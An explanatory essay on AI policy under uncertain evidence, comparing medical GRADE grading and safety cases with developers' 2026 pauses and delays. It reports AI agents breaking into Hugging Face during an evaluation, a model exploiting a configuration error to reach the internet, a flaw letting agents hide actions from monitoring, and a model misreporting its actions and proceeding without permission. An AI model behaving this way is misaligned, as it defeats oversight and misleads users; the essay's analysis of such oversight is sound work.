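In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and about which measures work arrives slowly. Governments therefore risk either acting too early, with measures that don't work, or acting too late to prevent serious harm.

Waiting for a careful study is safer when the problem is one that persists. Models have kept guessing for years, so a careful study of guessing will probably still apply when it comes out, but a study of one puzzle may not.

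Process rules partly resolve the dilemma, because a government can adopt them early and use the information they produce to decide whether to adopt stricter ones. But a registry of existing models doesn't show what a redesign would do, and an incident reporting system produces evidence only after something has gone wrong.

### How medicine grades its advice

Doctors also have to give advice based on imperfect evidence, and many medical organisations use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to do so. A GRADE panel first rates how certain the evidence about a treatment's effect is, then separately decides how strongly to recommend the treatment.

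The panel rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, contradict one another or are too small to give a precise result, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. It also lowers the rating if the evidence is "indirect", meaning that it comes from different patients, treatments or outcomes than those at issue. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

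A recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong one means that almost all well-informed patients would want the treatment. Their choice depends on side effects, costs and what they value, as well as on how certain the evidence is, so excellent evidence can still lead to a conditional recommendation. For example, a drug might reliably add three weeks of life but cause constant nausea.

A strong recommendation on low or very low certainty is normally a mistake. GRADE's developers list five situations in which it can be justified:

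- The patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that the treatment helps.
- The benefit is uncertain, but good evidence shows that the treatment is harmful or very expensive. The panel can then recommend strongly against it.
- Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and good evidence shows that one is less harmful or cheaper.
- Good evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful.
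- Good evidence shows a modest benefit, and weak evidence suggests that the treatment could cause a catastrophe. Again, the panel can recommend strongly against it.

The first of these cases is the only one in which a panel can strongly recommend something new mainly because it might help. The others favour avoiding harm or expense. The precaution GRADE allows therefore supports advising against a risky option more than it supports introducing an untested one.

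#### Grading the call for a fundamental shift

No GRADE panel has rated the recommendation in the *Nature* study, and GRADE wasn't made for software. The ratings below are informal and don't come from a published assessment, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with them.

GRADE rates evidence about the effects of a treatment, so applying it here means asking whether a redesigned model would make fewer unexpected errors than one built in the usual way. The *Nature* study has careful data on models built in the usual way but none on redesigned ones. Recommending a redesign on that basis would be like recommending a new drug because a survey had found that the disease was common. The table compares the call for a shift with a narrower recommendation to train models so that "I don't know" is rewarded more than a wrong answer.

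| | Fundamental shift | Rewarding "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence of an effect | None for the shift as a whole | Training experiments that changed only the reward |
| Starting level | Low at best | High |
| Inconsistency | Nothing to compare | Some, since a few models learned to decline too often |
| Indirectness | Serious, because the data concern existing designs | Serious, because the models were much smaller than commercial ones |
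| Certainty | Very low | Low |

A more generous assessor could ignore the inconsistency and rate the narrower recommendation as moderate. A "very low" rating means that nobody knows much about how well the change would work, and neither rating means that it wouldn't work.

The call for a fundamental shift doesn't fit any of the five exceptions. A wrong drug dose can be life-threatening, but the first exception also requires at least weak evidence that the treatment helps. An opponent of the shift could invoke the second exception, because a complete redesign would be very expensive and its benefit is uncertain. Under these criteria, the recommendation should be conditional at most.

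GRADE panels write "we recommend" when their advice is strong and "we suggest" when it is conditional. Zhou and colleagues' phrase, "highlight the need for a fundamental shift", reads like a strong recommendation. A graded version might be "We suggest that developers test training methods that reward models for declining to answer (low certainty)." Strong advice against letting people rely on an unchecked chatbot for drug doses would be easier to justify, since this resembles the fifth exception. That advice would limit how people use the model without requiring a new one.

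### Safety cases

GRADE and the high evidentiary standard both place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change, whereas a safety case places it on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them for the most advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

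Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a model that answers nurses' questions about doses. Its safety case would start with the claim that the model is safe enough for this use. To support that claim, the company might argue that the test questions resemble the ones nurses ask, that fewer than one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, and that a pharmacist will catch most of those errors. Each argument needs its own evidence. The second would require about 3,000 representative questions without a dangerous answer, and if the company had tested only 300, the safety case would be incomplete.

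A lack of evidence has opposite effects under the two standards. Under a high evidentiary standard, a government shouldn't require a redesign, because nobody knows how the redesigned model would perform. Under a safety-case regime, a company shouldn't sell current models for unsupervised work on drug doses, since they haven't been shown to be safe for it. A safety-case rule could put more pressure on developers to change their designs than a direct order would, because they couldn't sell hospitals a design that doesn't pass. It would also let developers choose the cheapest solution.

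On 28 September 2026 OpenAI adopted part of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

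*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, explains that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a test to earn rewards, and check whether models recognise when they are being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run) to find weak points, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models do. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

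The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they wouldn't stop a hospital from using an unreliable chatbot. They are also limited because a developer can only argue about hazards it has thought of. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worries about this reliance on lists. He thinks the full set of practices would be far better than the present situation but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

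#### Whether anyone else can check

A safety case is written by the party that wants to go ahead, so its value depends on whether others can reproduce the evidence. Outsiders can check the *Nature* study against its open data, but much of the evidence behind developers' safety claims is private.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is the kind of if-then rule that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI would set the levels partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

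OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the published figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. A model could therefore pass a dangerous level of capability without its perplexity showing it, a failure of construct validity that would limit the usefulness of any if-then rule based on perplexity.

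Outside assessors can fill part of the gap. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
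- If a model did reason about it, monitors could detect the reasoning.

A safety case needs separate, checkable claims like these. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, though readers may still have to accept some of those conclusions without seeing the evidence. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

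### What moved developers in 2026

Developers made several expensive decisions in 2026 on evidence well short of a high standard. In the first, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites a July incident in which the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. It also cites preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

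The break-in had happened, so nobody needed statistics to show that it was possible. But the finding about Astra was preliminary, and OpenAI acted before confirming it.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The models now train without internet access. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,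 but they said they had not verified the fixes.

#### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September is the one closest to the subject of the *Nature* study. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. She said it was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A false report of a completed task misleads a user who doesn't check it, just as a wrong answer that looks right does.

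In response, OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6, rather than build a new kind of model. In the terms of the *Nature* study, this is more "shaping up". Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical standard because a company can apply it within weeks, without deciding how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. But if every version guesses as often as the one before, every version passes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had the same hallucination rate, so a test for regression would not have flagged the newer model's guessing.

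#### Slowing down without an incident

By November OpenAI had made its new practices routine. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in one respect by acting without an incident to cite. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the initial training of its next model to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

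Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model runs from November to January, at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if progress on safety is too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei calls the delay a substantial concession because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic hasn't said what result would count as enough progress, so outsiders can't tell in advance what would lead it to resume training or wait longer.

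Amodei also wants legislation. WPXI lists three process rules: risk assessments, mandatory testing and evaluators placed inside companies. He would also add a substantive rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

#### Whether any of this was a redesign

| Decision in 2026 | Evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
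| OpenAI's pause, August | A break-in, and preliminary evidence about Astra | Training stopped for a time, and resources moved to safety |
| OpenAI's pause, September | One model's limited internet access | Stronger containment, and no internet access during training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Internal tests showing more deception and overreach | No release, and further training planned for the same base model |
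| OpenAI's safety documentation, September to November | Experience from earlier incidents | Reviews before training continues and before each new stage |
| Anthropic's delay, November | No particular incident | At least six weeks' delay, and a trial waiting period |

Most of these decisions changed the timing of training or the safeguards around it. None replaced the architecture or narrowed the range of tasks the models are meant for. OpenAI's advice to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests comes closest to a redesign, because it changes what training rewards. It would count as a "fundamental shift" under a broad definition, though OpenAI presents it as good practice within the existing method.

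The pauses were also easy to reverse, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. This helps to explain why one incident or a preliminary result was enough. The same evidence would not necessarily have justified abandoning language models. Developers' decisions to keep their designs also don't show that the designs are sound, because these companies have invested heavily in the current approach and none has published a comparison with a fundamentally different one.
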